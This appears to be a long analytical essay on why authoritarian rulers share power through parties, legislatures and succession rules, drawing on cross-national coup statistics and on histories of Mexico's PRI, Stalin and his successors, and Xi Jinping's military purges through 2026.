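Egorov and Sonin use their theory to explain why Vladimir Putin launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. During his quarter-century in power, he came to rely more on old personal connections than on professional officials, and he gave high government posts to as many as seven former bodyguards. Before the invasion, he ignored military and foreign policy experts who did not fully support it.

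This fits the account of how rulers choose advisers, but the model explains excessive caution better than it explains a reckless gamble, which is what the invasion looks like. In the table, the mediocre adviser makes the ruler's fall less likely, and most of the extra mistakes are needless precautions. That doesn't depend on the numbers in the table, because a ruler with more to lose will choose the adviser who leaves him the smaller chance of falling.

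Egorov and Sonin argue that people chosen for loyalty also fail to warn a ruler about disasters that don't involve treason. This is plausible, but it goes beyond their model. The ruler in the model also knows how poor his adviser's judgment is, so he might be expected to hesitate before starting a war on that adviser's advice.

Egorov and Sonin's other examples include Nicholas II's entry into the First World War and the Argentine junta's invasion of the Falklands in 1982. They picked these cases because they were disasters, so they can't show how often repressive rulers decide well. Egorov and Sonin discuss one apparent exception, Francisco Franco, who had been in power for about twenty years when his technocratic reforms of 1957–59 laid the foundation for Spain's economic boom. They reply that repression had fallen drastically by then, as their theory would require.

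The sociologist Konstantin Gaaze, whose book is the subject of Russia.Post's *‘Walking a Fine Line’* (2026), offers another explanation of the invasion, which he attributes to specific decisions, coalitions and disappointed expectations. Bad advice could have contributed to any of these, but showing that it was decisive would require knowing what Putin's advisers told him and whether better information would have changed his mind.

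## Cross-national statistics on institutions and survival

A single decision such as the invasion of Ukraine fits several theories, but records of many rulers can at least show whether those who govern with parties and legislatures stay in office longer. The models give reasons to expect either result, but most published comparisons suggest that these rulers do last longer. It is much harder to establish that the institutions are the cause.

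### Rulers with and without legislatures

Boix and Svolik compared authoritarian rulers with and without a legislature, and estimated how often coups and other events ended their time in office.

| | With a legislature | Without a legislature |
|---|---|---|
| Share of exits that were coups | 20% | 58% |
| Average time in office | 8.5 years | 6.1 years |
| Implied coups per 100 years of rule | 2.4 | 9.5 |
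| Implied other exits per 100 years of rule | 9.4 | 6.9 |

The first two rows are Boix and Svolik's figures, and the last two are a rough calculation from them. If rulers last 8.5 years on average, about 12 leave office per hundred years of rule, and a fifth of 12 is 2.4. By this calculation, coups were about a quarter as common where there was a legislature. Boix and Svolik's statistical model, which adjusts for other differences between regimes, estimates that coups removed sitting rulers at about eight times the rate (the hazard) where there was no legislature.

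The difference in time in office is much smaller than the difference in coups. Rulers with legislatures seem to have left office in other ways somewhat more often, perhaps because more of them retired or handed over power under a rule. If they had left in those ways as rarely as rulers without legislatures did, they would have averaged nearly 11 years in office instead of 8.5. A legislature may affect how a ruler leaves office more than when he leaves. That could still matter a great deal to him, since a coup is more dangerous than retirement.

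### Money and patrons in place of allies

Boix and Svolik's theory also predicts that rulers who are already strong will be less likely to create a legislature. To test this, Boix and Svolik used indicators of how much power a ruler could get without domestic allies.

One indicator of how much a ruler needs to bargain is how far the country depends on a few exports. A ruler who controls the only large mine and the port can raise money without bargaining with merchants, manufacturers and landowners. Between 1950 and 1990, a dictatorship had a 15 per cent chance each year of creating a legislature if its economy was diversified, and a 4 per cent chance if it had a single export. At those rates, the average wait would be about 7 years in a diversified economy and 25 in a single-export one.

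Foreign support is another possible substitute for domestic allies. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union supplied friendly rulers with money, weapons and sometimes troops. Much of this support ended around 1990, and Boix and Svolik find that dictatorships then became more likely to create legislatures. The theory predicts this, but Western donors also began to ask for parliaments and elections in return for aid, so rulers may have opened parliaments to get aid rather than because they needed their allies more.

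Oil exports mostly have no effect in Boix and Svolik's tests. This is awkward for the theory, because oil is the standard example of income that a ruler can collect without much cooperation from his subjects. Oil also makes office more valuable, which in their model gives a ruler more reason to keep his promises and stay in office. This does not explain why export concentration matters and oil does not, because copper or cocoa should have the same effect. The export measure may reflect something else about these countries, such as poverty or weak administration.

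Rulers with mining revenue or foreign patrons are the nearest historical equivalents to a ruler who gets his force and administration from machines, but they are not very close. Mining revenue can replace taxes, and a foreign patron can replace some soldiers, but the ruler still needs people to run his ministries and, in most cases, to command his garrisons.

### Whether secure rulers create legislatures

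Legislatures might be more common among secure rulers because secure rulers are more likely to create them. Suppose that legislatures have no effect on the risk of a coup. Half of all rulers are secure, with a 2 per cent risk of a coup each year, and half are insecure, with a 16 per cent risk. Four in five secure rulers have a legislature, but only one in five insecure rulers does. The average risk would be 4.8 per cent with a legislature and 13.2 per cent without one. A researcher who could not tell the two kinds of ruler apart would conclude that legislatures cut the risk by almost two-thirds.

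Producing an eightfold gap in this way requires more extreme numbers. The insecure rulers would have to face a risk of around 30 per cent a year, and 19 out of 20 rulers in each group would have to make the expected choice. Selection of this kind could therefore explain a good part of Boix and Svolik's estimate, but probably not all of it. The export result also counts against the idea that secure rulers create legislatures, at least if their security comes from money. If that were so, rulers with a concentrated source of income should have created more legislatures, but they created fewer.

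Coups can also produce the pattern directly, because officers who seize power often close the legislature. Their leader then has no legislature in his first years, which are the most dangerous ones in Svolik's model. Comparing rulers who have been in office for the same length of time removes part of this problem. The comparison doesn't help if the countries where officers keep closing legislatures are also the ones where coups are most common for other reasons.

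Boix and Svolik caution that, in their estimates, having a political party "predicts" whether a ruler dies of natural causes. The estimates are of a hazard, the rate of natural death among rulers still in office, so parties would not change it merely by preventing coups and letting more rulers live out their days in office. Parties also have no obvious way of changing how quickly rulers fall ill and die. Rulers with parties must therefore differ from other rulers in some way that the model does not account for, such as age or health, and that difference could also affect the risk of a coup.

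Rulers may also change their institutions because they expect a coup or a revolution. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022) tested this in *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats*. They estimated each ruler's risk of a coup and of a revolution from his health, his experience, the economy and the existing institutions, then used those risks to predict how the institutions would change. Rulers at high risk of a revolution tended to widen the group whose support they depended on, while those at high risk of a coup tended to narrow it. The estimated risks predicted these changes at least as well as actual coups and revolutions did.

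If this is right, a ruler who fears his allies may shut the council where they meet. If a coup happens anyway, it appears in the data as a coup against a ruler without a council, which makes the council look more protective than it was. The coups he prevents do not appear in the data. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith also expect a ruler whose allies think he is dying to widen his coalition, because his successor will bear most of the cost, so health and institutions could become connected in this way. One weakness of their test is that they estimate the risks partly from existing institutions and the economy, either of which might lead to institutional change even if no one feared a coup.

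### Coups from inside and outside the ruling coalition

A council is supposed to reassure the ruler's allies, so it should do little to deter an officer who has no seat on it. Kim and Sudduth's *Political institutions and coups in dictatorships* tests this by separating two kinds of coup. In a reshuffling coup, members of the ruling group replace the ruler and keep the regime, as Argentina's junta did in the early 1970s. In a regime-changing coup, the plotters replace the whole ruling group, as officers did in overthrowing the monarchies of Egypt in 1952, Iraq in 1958 and Libya in 1969.

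Kim and Sudduth's data cover 118 authoritarian countries from 1946 to 2010. Of 310 coup attempts, 117 were reshuffling coups and 193 were regime-changing coups. Regimes with parties and legislatures had fewer reshuffling attempts than those without them, but about as many regime-changing attempts. The result held when Kim and Sudduth used matching to compare otherwise similar regimes. In *Dictators beware!*, a summary of the research, Sudduth adds that the estimates for regime-changing coups are precise enough to rule out any sizeable effect.

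Separate figures for the two kinds of coup are better evidence for the theory than a single figure for all coups. If regimes with legislatures were simply more secure to begin with, they should have had fewer coups of both kinds, but they had fewer only of the kind carried out by people to whom the ruler had made promises.

Some of this difference could come from how researchers classify coups. An officer who overthrows the head of a one-party state will usually abolish the party, which makes his coup regime-changing. If he overthrows a general in a junta that has no party, he can leave everything else as it was, so his coup is more likely to count as a reshuffle. But if classification explained the whole difference, regime-changing coups would be more common where there are parties, and Kim and Sudduth do not find this.

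Their result also suggests that institutions give a ruler only limited protection, since 62 per cent of the attempts were of a kind that parties and legislatures do not seem to prevent. It also bears on Svolik's finding that regime insiders carry out most forced removals, since some of those insiders were probably officers outside the ruling coalition, to whom the ruler had never promised anything.

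### Parties that end with their founders

These tests have mostly treated a party or legislature as something a regime either has or lacks. Anne Meng argues in *Constraining Dictatorship* (2020) that the mere presence of these institutions is weak evidence of whether anyone constrains the ruler. She begins with Tanzania and Guinea, which looked much alike after independence. Both had a single ruling party, a legislature that met regularly and elections on schedule. Julius Nyerere retired as president of Tanzania in 1985, his chosen successor took over, and the party still governs. Ahmed Sékou Touré of Guinea died in 1984 before anyone had settled the succession. The army seized power, disbanded the party at once, dissolved the legislature and abolished the constitution.

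Meng (2019), in *Ruling Parties in Authoritarian Regimes*, looked for the same pattern in dictatorships around the world from 1946 to 2008. She measured a party's strength by whether it survived the death or departure of its founding leader. Most ruling parties did not, including many in countries that other researchers had classified as single-party regimes. A party that ceases to exist when its founder dies probably had little power of its own to hold him to his promises.

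The test is easy to apply, but it measures a party's durability rather than how much it constrains the ruler. A party might have restrained its founder for twenty years and then collapsed in a quarrel over his successor, or it might have obeyed him throughout and survived because his successor found it useful. Researchers can apply the test only after the founder has gone, so it can't show whether a party is restraining a current ruler.

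Meng's cases also show that a ruler can last a long time without constraints. Mobutu Sese Seko in Congo and Rafael Trujillo in the Dominican Republic each held power for about three decades while keeping other powerful people weak. Mobutu had an official party, but it mainly glorified him, and he took the defence ministry himself. Both regimes ended with their leaders. Whether institutions promote survival therefore depends partly on whether "survival" refers to the ruler or the regime. Boix and Svolik's figures on time in office measure the ruler's survival.

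The evidence on whether parties help regimes survive is mixed. Ezrow and Frantz (2011), in *State Institutions and the Survival of Dictatorships*, find that dictatorships with parties and legislatures last longer and cope better with a change of leader. Meng, in *Autocratic Constitutions and Leadership Succession in Dictatorial Regimes*, examines successions around the world from 1946 to 2015 and finds that having a ruling party is not a strong predictor of a peaceful succession. The two findings do not directly contradict each other, because a regime can survive a violent succession.

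Researchers also disagree about the basic counts. Meng reports that dictators had a ruling party 87 per cent of the time between 1946 and 2008, while Sudduth gives a figure of about 73 per cent for 1946–2010. Because most regimes have a party, any comparison between regimes with and without one depends heavily on which regimes a researcher classifies as having none. Meng's sources list 471 coup attempts in dictatorships between 1950 and 2014, while Kim and Sudduth count 310 over an equally long period.

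### Defence ministers and named successors

Meng proposes looking at who holds the posts from which someone could challenge the ruler. Her measures include whether the constitution specifies who takes over if the president dies, whether somebody other than the president is vice-president or defence minister, and how long that person stays in the job. Tanzania's constitution designates the vice-president as successor, and its presidents rarely changed their vice-presidents. In Guinea, Touré had no prime minister or defence minister for more than half his time in office, and his defence ministers lasted less than three years on average.

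These posts strengthen the people who hold them. They also make it easier for the ruler's other allies to act together, because the allies know whom to support if the ruler breaks his promises. According to Meng, a ruler who accepts such constraints gives someone else power that can be used against him.

A ruler might share power because she is weak. Meng explains why in *Accessing the State*, using a model with two periods, each with spoils worth 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an ally now has a 90 per cent chance of overthrowing the ruler, and that fighting destroys a tenth of the spoils. The winner takes what is left in both periods, so fighting now is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 2 = 1.62 to the ally. His chance in the second period could be anywhere from 0 to 90 per cent, and averages 45. If he waits, he can expect at most 1 now and 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.405 later. That total of 1.405 is less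 than 1.62, so he fights now even if the ruler offers him all the spoils of the first period.

Suppose she makes him vice-president, which guarantees that his later chance will not fall below 48 per cent. His average chance rises to 69 per cent, the second period is worth 0.62 to him, and he can accept peace. The ruler gives up all of the first period's spoils and keeps 0.38 of the second's, which is better than the 0.18 she could expect from fighting. A stronger ruler could buy the ally off without giving him the post.

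If weak rulers are the ones who accept constraints, they should suffer more coups than other rulers, so a simple comparison would make constraints look less useful than they are. Yet in Meng's data on 46 countries in sub-Saharan Africa from independence to 2010, regimes with succession rules and stable appointments to top posts lasted longer, had fewer coup attempts and were much more likely to change leaders peacefully (Wescott 2021, reviewing *Constraining Dictatorship*). Term limits mattered much less, apparently because they do not determine who comes next.

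Wescott considers it a strength that Meng's measures do not depend on experts' opinions of how powerful a party is. But they miss important facts, such as whether a defence minister is the president's brother, or whether the army is loyal to the minister's deputy instead of to him. Time in a post is also partly a result of stability, since a coup usually ends the defence minister's career along with the president's. Succession rules are less open to this objection, because rulers usually adopt them within their first year and seldom revoke them.

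Frantz and Stein (2017), in *Countering Coups*, also find that succession rules protect rulers from coup attempts, but they explain the effect differently, arguing that the rules give some potential plotters a reason to wait. Suppose the presidency is worth 10, a coup has an even chance of success, and a reward next year is worth 0.9 of the same reward now. For an heir who is certain to take over in five years, waiting is worth 5.9 and a coup is worth 5, so he has no reason to attempt one. If he had to compete with three equally placed rivals when the president left, waiting would be worth only about 1.5, and he would do better to attempt a coup.

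In this account, the rule makes it harder for allies to unite against the ruler, whereas in Meng's account it helps them unite, which deters him from cheating them. Both accounts predict fewer coups, so counting coups cannot show which is right. Researchers would have to look at how rulers treat their allies after adopting a rule, for instance whether they dismiss fewer ministers.

Naming an heir also gives his rivals a reason to act before he takes over. Meng (2021), in *Winning the Game of Thrones*, argues that the heir therefore needs resources of his own, and that naming someone without a power base is ineffective. In her data on African constitutions, regimes that make the vice-president the successor are more likely to have peaceful transitions. For example, when Tanzania's President John Magufuli died in office in March 2021, his vice-president, Samia Suluhu Hassan, succeeded him as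 the constitution required.

### Parties that replace armed allies

A party can also protect a ruler by making his original allies less important. *How Dictatorships Work* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz 2018) studies rulers who seized power with the help of armed men and created a party afterwards. Such a ruler may be unable to make a lasting bargain with his officers if they are divided, because one faction can attempt a coup even when the others are satisfied. A party gives him civilian supporters to counterbalance the officers. Geddes and her co-authors find that rulers are more likely to create parties when the group that seized power is divided into factions. Once a party exists, coups become less common, and both the ruler and the regime tend to last longer.

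Boix and Svolik's theory also predicts fewer coups where there is a party, but for nearly the opposite reason. In their account, a party helps the allies hold the ruler to his promises, whereas in *How Dictatorships Work* it makes him less dependent on those allies. A researcher who recorded only parties and coups would count a regime of the second kind as evidence for power-sharing, even though its officers are less able to enforce the bargain than before.

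When a party began may also matter, since one that existed before the regime took power tends to have its own base of support. Meng and Paine find that regimes founded in rebellion, whose leaders already had commanders to share power with, are typically very durable. *Party Origins, Party Infrastructural Strength and Governance Outcomes* uses data on all autocratic ruling parties since the Second World War. It finds that strong local party branches improve public services only where the party came to power through a social movement that overthrew the old system. This finding is not about survival, but it is another reason to doubt that all ruling parties serve the same function.

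### Institutions as a reflection of power

Even a perfect measure of institutions might leave out what keeps a regime together. In *The Institutional Turn in Comparative Authoritarianism*, Pepinsky (2013) reviews three prominent books on ruling parties and argues that they neglect the possibility that parties and legislatures are "epiphenomenal", meaning by-products of deeper political and economic relations with little effect of their own. For example, if a ruler and the big landowners need each other, they may set up a parliament and also refrain from overthrowing each other. The parliament would then be correlated with stability without causing it.

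Pepinsky (2014), in *Authoritarianism*, adds that the same institution can do different things in different regimes. One legislature might divide oil money between regional bosses, while another might help the ruler find out who dares to complain, so an average over both may not describe either one. Measures of how much influence a legislature has, like those in the power-sharing dataset described earlier, help with this problem but do not solve the first one, because strong allies may be the reason a legislature has influence.

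Kim and Sudduth's result does not settle the question either. Allies on good terms with the ruler might hold regular party meetings and also have no wish to replace him, so reshuffling coups would be less common even if the meetings had no effect. A convincing test would need a change in institutions that was unrelated to the balance of power. The reforms that donors demanded after the Cold War come fairly close, but a ruler who creates a parliament to satisfy a donor has good reason to make it weak.

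Meng agrees with Pepinsky that a rule on paper does not bind a ruler, and that an institution constrains him only if it changes who has power. But she thinks an appointment can itself change who has power, since a defence minister may become powerful because of the job. Boix and Svolik likewise say that a council works only while the ruler's allies could win a rebellion. None of these accounts gives much reason to expect an institution to keep restraining a ruler after his allies have lost the power to hurt him. The accounts differ on what institutions add while the allies still have that power.

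Pepinsky wants researchers to keep using cross-national statistics, which he thinks are good at ruling out explanations based on the peculiarities of one country. But he argues that they need to study individual regimes closely to learn what the participants are really fighting over and how their institutions reflect it.

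## Regime histories from Mexico, the Soviet Union and China

In Mexico, the Soviet Union and China, one party governed for decades, and historians can say fairly precisely who could have removed the ruler at a given time. Mexico's presidents left office on schedule from 1934 to 2000. Stalin freed himself from the committees that could once have dismissed him, and Xi Jinping seems to have done the same.

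### Mexico before and after 1929

In the two decades after the revolution of 1910, most of those who removed Mexican presidents were generals. Victoriano Huerta overthrew Francisco Madero in 1913, and Madero's guards murdered him. Venustiano Carranza died in 1920 while fleeing a revolt led by officers from the state of Sonora. One of those officers, Álvaro Obregón, became president and had to fight much of his own army in 1923–24, when he backed Plutarco Elías Calles as his successor. Congress then amended the constitution so that Obregón could return to office. The government shot two generals who had planned to run against him. He won the election of July 1928, and a Catholic militant assassinated him 16 days later.

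After President-elect Álvaro Obregón was assassinated, Calles, the outgoing president, had to convince the other generals that he would not take Obregón's place. He told Congress in September 1928 that he would never return to the presidency. In March 1929 he founded the party that later became the Institutional Revolutionary Party, or PRI.

Magaloni treats this as a model of how a ruler can make a promise believable. In her account, the ruler has no reason to give anything to an ally who isn't conspiring, and a bribe won't stop an ally whose conspiracy is strong enough to win, because he can take everything. A seat in the legislature doesn't solve the problem, because the ruler can ignore its holder or take the seat away. She argues that the ruler gains credibility by handing the power to appoint people to a party that his allies expect to last.

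Suppose, with invented numbers, that the presidency is worth 10 a year for life and that everyone values next year's income at 0.9 of this year's. The office is then worth 100. A general has a 30 per cent chance of seizing it, and the money and danger involved in trying count as a loss of 15, so plotting is worth 0.3 × 100 − 15 = 15 to him. A party career that starts next year with a post worth 3, and improves by 3 per cent a year, is worth 37 if he can count on it. Since 15 is about 41 per cent of 37, he should stay loyal if he thinks the party is at least 41 per cent likely to give him that career. If the president makes every appointment himself, a general who has sent his troops home can expect a much lower chance.

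Limiting presidents to one six-year term also helps, because it makes seizing the presidency less rewarding. In the example, the limit reduces the value of the presidency from 100 to 47, and plotting is then worth about −1. Magaloni thinks Calles could make his deal with the other warlords only because he ruled out his own re-election. But the limit makes seizing the presidency less rewarding only if a general who did so would also have to leave after six years. He would have already broken bigger rules and might ignore this one, so the other generals would have to be ready to turn on him if he stayed.

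Calles kept his promise about the title but did not give up power straight away. Three presidents served between 1928 and 1934 while he dominated politics from behind the scenes, and one of them, Pascual Ortiz Rubio, resigned in 1932 after losing his support. Lázaro Cárdenas, who took office in December 1934 with Calles's backing, ended this arrangement. He won over the unions, replaced Calles's followers in the cabinet and the army, and in April 1936 put Calles on a plane to the United States.

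From then on the president was the most powerful man in Mexico. He controlled the party and in practice chose its next presidential candidate, a custom Mexicans called the *dedazo*, or pointing of the finger. This doesn't fit Magaloni's argument very well, since Mexican presidents kept most of the power to appoint, though they lost it after six years. A politician passed over by one president could hope for better from the next. A 1933 ban on consecutive terms in Congress also opened up a large number of seats at every election.

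The last significant military revolt, by Saturnino Cedillo in 1938–39, failed, and every president since 1946 has been a civilian. If the threat of armed rebellion had been all that upheld the one-term limit, presidents should have begun to ignore it around that time. Around 1950, supporters of President Miguel Alemán suggested keeping him in office, but Cárdenas and other senior figures opposed the idea, and Alemán left on time. Eleven presidents in a row each served a single six-year term before the PRI lost the presidency in 2000.

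Their allies could still hurt them in other ways. Magaloni stresses that Mexico, unlike the Soviet Union, let other parties run in elections, so a leading politician who lost out inside the PRI could leave and run against it. Cuauhtémoc Cárdenas, the former president's son, did so in 1988 and received 31 per cent of the official vote, in an election that many Mexicans believe he won. Leaving is much less dangerous than attempting a coup, so the threat to leave is more believable, and it can also bring down the whole regime. In Magaloni's data for 1950–2000, party regimes outlasted military ones, but party regimes that allowed other parties to compete were shorter-lived than those that did not.

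The Mexican limit therefore remained in place after the generals who had first made it necessary were gone. Presidents' allies still had some leverage, because presidents needed governors, union leaders and people who could bring out voters.

### Stalin and the party's appointments

The Communist Party already decided who got which job when Stalin became its general secretary in April 1922. By Magaloni's argument, this should have made his colleagues fairly safe. But Stalin ran the office that handled the appointments, so the party's control over jobs gave him that power.

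In the 1920s the Politburo, a committee of about seven leaders, settled major questions by vote. The Central Committee, made up of several dozen officials, could dismiss Stalin, the general secretary. But Stalin's office selected the regional party secretaries, who had a large say in choosing delegates to party congresses. The congresses elected the Central Committee, which confirmed Stalin in his post. The historian Robert Daniels called this a "circular flow of power". Each appointment was such a small power grab that nobody would have risked a fight over it.

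Some of Stalin's colleagues saw the danger early. In the summer of 1923, while on holiday in the Caucasus, Grigory Zinoviev and several others discussed how to bring Stalin's office under control. As a result, Zinoviev, Leon Trotsky and Nikolai Bukharin received seats on the bureau that supervised appointments. They hardly ever attended, apparently because they found the work too dull, whereas Boix and Svolik's model assumes that allies who can monitor the ruler will do so.

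The Central Committee had a clear opportunity to remove Stalin in May 1924, when its members heard a letter from Lenin, who had died in January, advising them to do so. They kept him, partly because Zinoviev and Lev Kamenev wanted his help against Trotsky. Stalin later turned on those two with Bukharin's help, and in 1928–29 he defeated Bukharin with the help of men who owed their careers to Stalin. According to Svolik, Stalin gradually defeated his actual and potential rivals, then brought the main Soviet institutions under his personal authority.

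It is harder to say when Stalin's allies lost the ability to remove him. Oleg Khlevniuk, who studied the Politburo's papers for *Master of the House*, finds that its members still had some independence in the early 1930s, when they defended their own ministries and subordinates and sometimes threatened to resign. The terror of 1937–38 ended this independence. Nikita Khrushchev said in a 1956 speech that the police had arrested and shot 98 of the 139 full and candidate members whom the 1934 congress elected to the Central Committee.

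The Politburo met about once a week in the late 1920s, but by the end of the 1930s it hardly ever held a formal meeting. Thirteen years passed between the party congresses of 1939 and 1952. In Boix and Svolik's model, a cancelled meeting is a warning to the allies that the ruler has broken the agreement. Stalin's allies could not have missed the warning, but by then they could do nothing about it. It is fairly clear in this case that Stalin won control over people's careers and lives before the meetings stopped.

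### The Soviet leadership after 1953

When Stalin died on 5 March 1953, his colleagues already had practice governing together. *Cold Peace*, a history of his last years by Yoram Gorlizki and Oleg Khlevniuk based on Soviet archives, describes how they had regularly met in committees without him to run the government, especially during his long holidays in the south. These committees had not limited Stalin at all, but they gave his successors a working routine.

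Stalin's other successors most feared Lavrentii Beria, who controlled the police. Army officers arrested him at a leadership meeting in June 1953, and a court had him shot in December. The others then placed the police under the party's collective control. The party never again executed a member of its top leadership for losing a power struggle. In *Stalin and Mao Dictators and Leaders*, Gill (2023) disputes the common view that authoritarian rule is always dog-eat-dog, and the decades after Beria's death are good evidence for his position.

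Khrushchev, now the party's first secretary, faced two attempts to remove him. In June 1957 most members of the Presidium, as the Politburo was then called, voted to dismiss him. He answered that only the Central Committee could do that. Georgy Zhukov, the defence minister, used military aircraft to bring its members to Moscow, where they overturned the vote. Khrushchev's opponents lost their posts but were not killed. Vyacheslav Molotov became ambassador to Mongolia, and Georgy Malenkov went to manage a power station in Kazakhstan. Four months later Khrushchev dismissed Zhukov, who had helped him keep his post.

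Many of the people who had saved Khrushchev were regional party secretaries, and he then made their positions much less secure. A 1961 rule required party committees to replace a fixed share of their members at every election. In 1962 he split most regional party organisations into one for industry and one for agriculture, which left many secretaries in charge of only half of what they had run. In October 1964 the Presidium called him back from a holiday on the Black Sea to remove him. Leonid Brezhnev and the other organisers of the removal had the head of the KGB on their side, and this time the Central Committee supported them. Khrushchev retired with a pension. His successors reunited the regional organisations within weeks and dropped the rule on replacing committee members in 1966.

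Khrushchev's removal in 1964 comes close to Myerson's strong court. He had threatened the security of the people he depended on, and they talked to one another and removed him. His successor, Brezhnev, was careful not to threaten them in the same way, and he stayed in office until he died 18 years later.

Joseph Torigian is more sceptical about the role of voting. His book on the struggles after Stalin and Mao, the subject of Democracy Paradox's *Deng Xiaoping is Not Who You Think He is* (2023), argues that personal prestige, compromising material and control of the army and police decided them. The events of 1957 and 1964 are consistent with this, since the side with more support from the army and police won both times. In 1957 each side also had a rule to appeal to, and Zhukov's help let Khrushchev's version prevail. But Zhukov's planes were carrying voters to a meeting, and both sides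 evidently believed that a Central Committee vote would settle the matter. That belief gave ordinary committee members a power they had not had under Stalin.

### China's rules under Jiang and Hu

Deng Xiaoping became China's dominant leader soon after Mao died in 1976, and he wanted to prevent anyone from concentrating power as Mao had. The measures he and his colleagues introduced included fixed terms of office, term limits, a mandatory retirement age and regular meetings of party bodies (Shirk 2018, *China in Xi's "New Era"*). Shirk regards the regular handover of power by living leaders as the centrepiece of these reforms and a rare achievement for a communist regime.

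At first these measures did little to protect whoever held the party's highest title. Deng ruled without holding that title, and as the Wilson Center notes, Jiang Zemin was the only one of the four nominal leaders under him to finish a full term. Deng and a group of veteran leaders known as the elders forced out Hu Yaobang in 1987 and Zhao Ziyang in 1989. They could do so because they had standing in the party and Deng had the army's support.

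Jiang led the party until 2002 and Hu Jintao until 2012, and under them the rules seemed to work. The party held a congress every five years. Retirement ages applied to the Central Committee and, starting in 1997, to the Politburo. Cheng Li, in Brookings' *Chinese Politics in the Xi Jinping Era* (2016), describes Jiang and Hu as only "first among equals" in the Politburo Standing Committee, the seven to nine people at the top of the party.

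Svolik attributed this to a balance of power between two coalitions in the party. Neither could impose a ruler who answered only to it, so both benefited from limits on whoever held the post. In 2012, shortly before Xi became leader, Svolik wrote that Xi would be expected to serve no more than two five-year terms. Ma (2016) argues similarly in *Term Limits and Authoritarian Power Sharing* that a fixed term and a successor chosen in advance make the ruler's promise to share power credible and help other leaders act together if he breaks it. But Ma also argues that a regime can often adopt these rules only if power is already evenly balanced.

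Fewsmith (2021), in *Balances, Norms and Institutions*, thinks that Svolik and many China specialists mistook a temporary balance for a set of rules. He describes a good deal of rule-bending in the period. The Politburo retirement age of 70, introduced in 1997, forced out Jiang's rival Qiao Shi, but Jiang stayed on at 71. When Jiang stepped down as party leader in 2002, he enlarged the Standing Committee from seven members to nine and put more of his protégés on it. He also remained chairman of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, for another two years. In his ten years as leader, Hu was never able to appoint his own followers as the commission's vice-chairmen.

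Jiang was arguably still more powerful than Hu after he retired. If so, the formal rules under Hu mainly constrained Hu himself.

### Xi's removal of the limits

Xi became party leader in November 2012 with few close associates around him. At least three of the seven members of the new Standing Committee came from Jiang's network. *When Can Dictators Go It Alone?*, a study by Andrew Leber and co-authors reported by Public Radio International (2022), argues that an influential old guard makes a new leader less likely to overturn power-sharing arrangements. By that reasoning, Xi seemed unlikely to overturn them.

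Xi Jinping used corruption arrests against senior party and military figures. An unwritten norm had protected current and former members of the Standing Committee from prosecution, but in July 2014 the party announced an investigation of Zhou Yongkang, a former member who had been in charge of the police. Xu Caihou and Guo Boxiong, two former vice-chairmen of the military commission, were also targeted. Fewsmith believes that the leadership and influential retirees, including Jiang, must have discussed and approved the move against Zhou. He thinks Xi had a mandate to clean up the party but went well beyond it.

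This looks much like Svolik's 2009 model, in which allies can't tell a power grab from legitimate government. Corruption at the top was real, so removing a corrupt official looked the same from outside as removing a rival, and often the official was both. Each removal also left one fewer person who might have objected to the next.

By the party congress of October 2017, investigators had removed 17 full members of the Central Committee, compared with a previous record of four. Close associates of Xi took 10 of the 15 open Politburo seats below the Standing Committee. Nobody on the new Standing Committee was young enough to be an obvious successor, which removed one of Ma's two safeguards. China's legislature removed the other on 11 March 2018, when it abolished the two-term limit on the state presidency by 2,958 votes to 2. Xi received a third term as party leader in October 2022 and a third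 term as president the following March.

The presidency is the least powerful of Xi's three posts. Neither the party leadership nor the chairmanship of the military commission had a formal term limit, so he could legally have kept both after 2023 without changing the constitution. The amendment mattered more as an announcement that he did not plan to leave than as a legal change.

### The Central Military Commission

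Xi chose six officers to serve under him on the military commission in October 2022, and five of them have since lost their posts.

| Member in October 2022 | Role | What happened to him |
|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping | Chairman | Still chairman |
| Zhang Youxia | Vice-chairman | Under investigation from January 2026; lost his state commission seat on 28 August; the party expelled him on 21 September |
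| He Weidong | Vice-chairman | The party expelled him in October 2025 |
| Li Shangfu | Member, later defence minister | Lost his posts in October 2023; the party expelled him in June 2024 |
| Liu Zhenli | Chief of the Joint Staff Department | Same dates as Zhang Youxia |
| Miao Hua | Head of political work | Lost his seat in June 2025; the party expelled him in October 2025 |
| Zhang Shengmin | Head of military discipline | Vice-chairman since October 2025; joined the Politburo on 29 October 2026 |

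Chiang Rai Times' *China's Military Purge Intensifies as Xi Jinping Ousts 3 Star General* (2025) treated Miao's removal as a tightening of Xi's control. In January 2026 the authorities announced investigations of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, according to CNA's *China removes ex-top general Zhang from Central Military Commission* (2026). AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026) reported that their removal in August left only two of the commission's seven members active, including Xi. Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026) attributed the expulsions to "serious discipline and law violations", a phrase that could mean either theft or disloyalty.

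The party followed its usual procedures. The Politburo approved the reports on both men, and the Central Committee met from 26 to 29 October and confirmed the changes. People's Daily's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026) puts attendance at 162 full members and 117 non-voting alternates, so about a quarter of the 376 people chosen in 2022 were missing. Kommersant's Russian-language *На пленуме ЦК КПК из партии исключили 33 высокопоставленных чиновника* (2026), citing Reuters and NBC News, reports that the party expelled 33 former senior officials, including a second former Politburo member, Ma Xingrui. Some of the other absences must have more ordinary causes, such as illness or death.

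The same meeting promoted Zhang Shengmin to the Politburo. ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026) describes him as the commission's only member besides Xi. A commission that small is of little use to officers who want to compare how the ruler has treated them. The article adds that most observers expect Xi to secure a fourth term as party leader in about a year.

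Zhang Youxia's case is the most surprising because he was close to Xi. Xi kept him on in October 2022, when he was 72 and past the usual retirement age of 68. An official who stays in office by exception depends on the person who granted it. The weakening of the retirement norm had presumably benefited Zhang, but it also left him with less protection.

Xi now seems to be an established autocrat, at least if the test is who controls promotions in the army and the police. His continued removal of generals is weak evidence of whether he still fears them, because Stalin was having senior colleagues shot as late as 1950, when no one could have challenged him. The Straits Times' *China's purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability* (2026) reports that the purges have strengthened Xi's control of the armed forces but left key commands vacant and raised doubts about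 whether China is ready for a war, particularly over Taiwan.

### Whether the rules ever bound anyone

One reading of this history is that the balance of power shifted first and the rules then broke down. On this reading, Svolik's theory is sound, and his forecast about Xi failed because the balance it depended on did not last. Most of the sequence fits: the arrests came in 2014, Xi's associates filled the Politburo in 2017, and China abolished the term limit in 2018.

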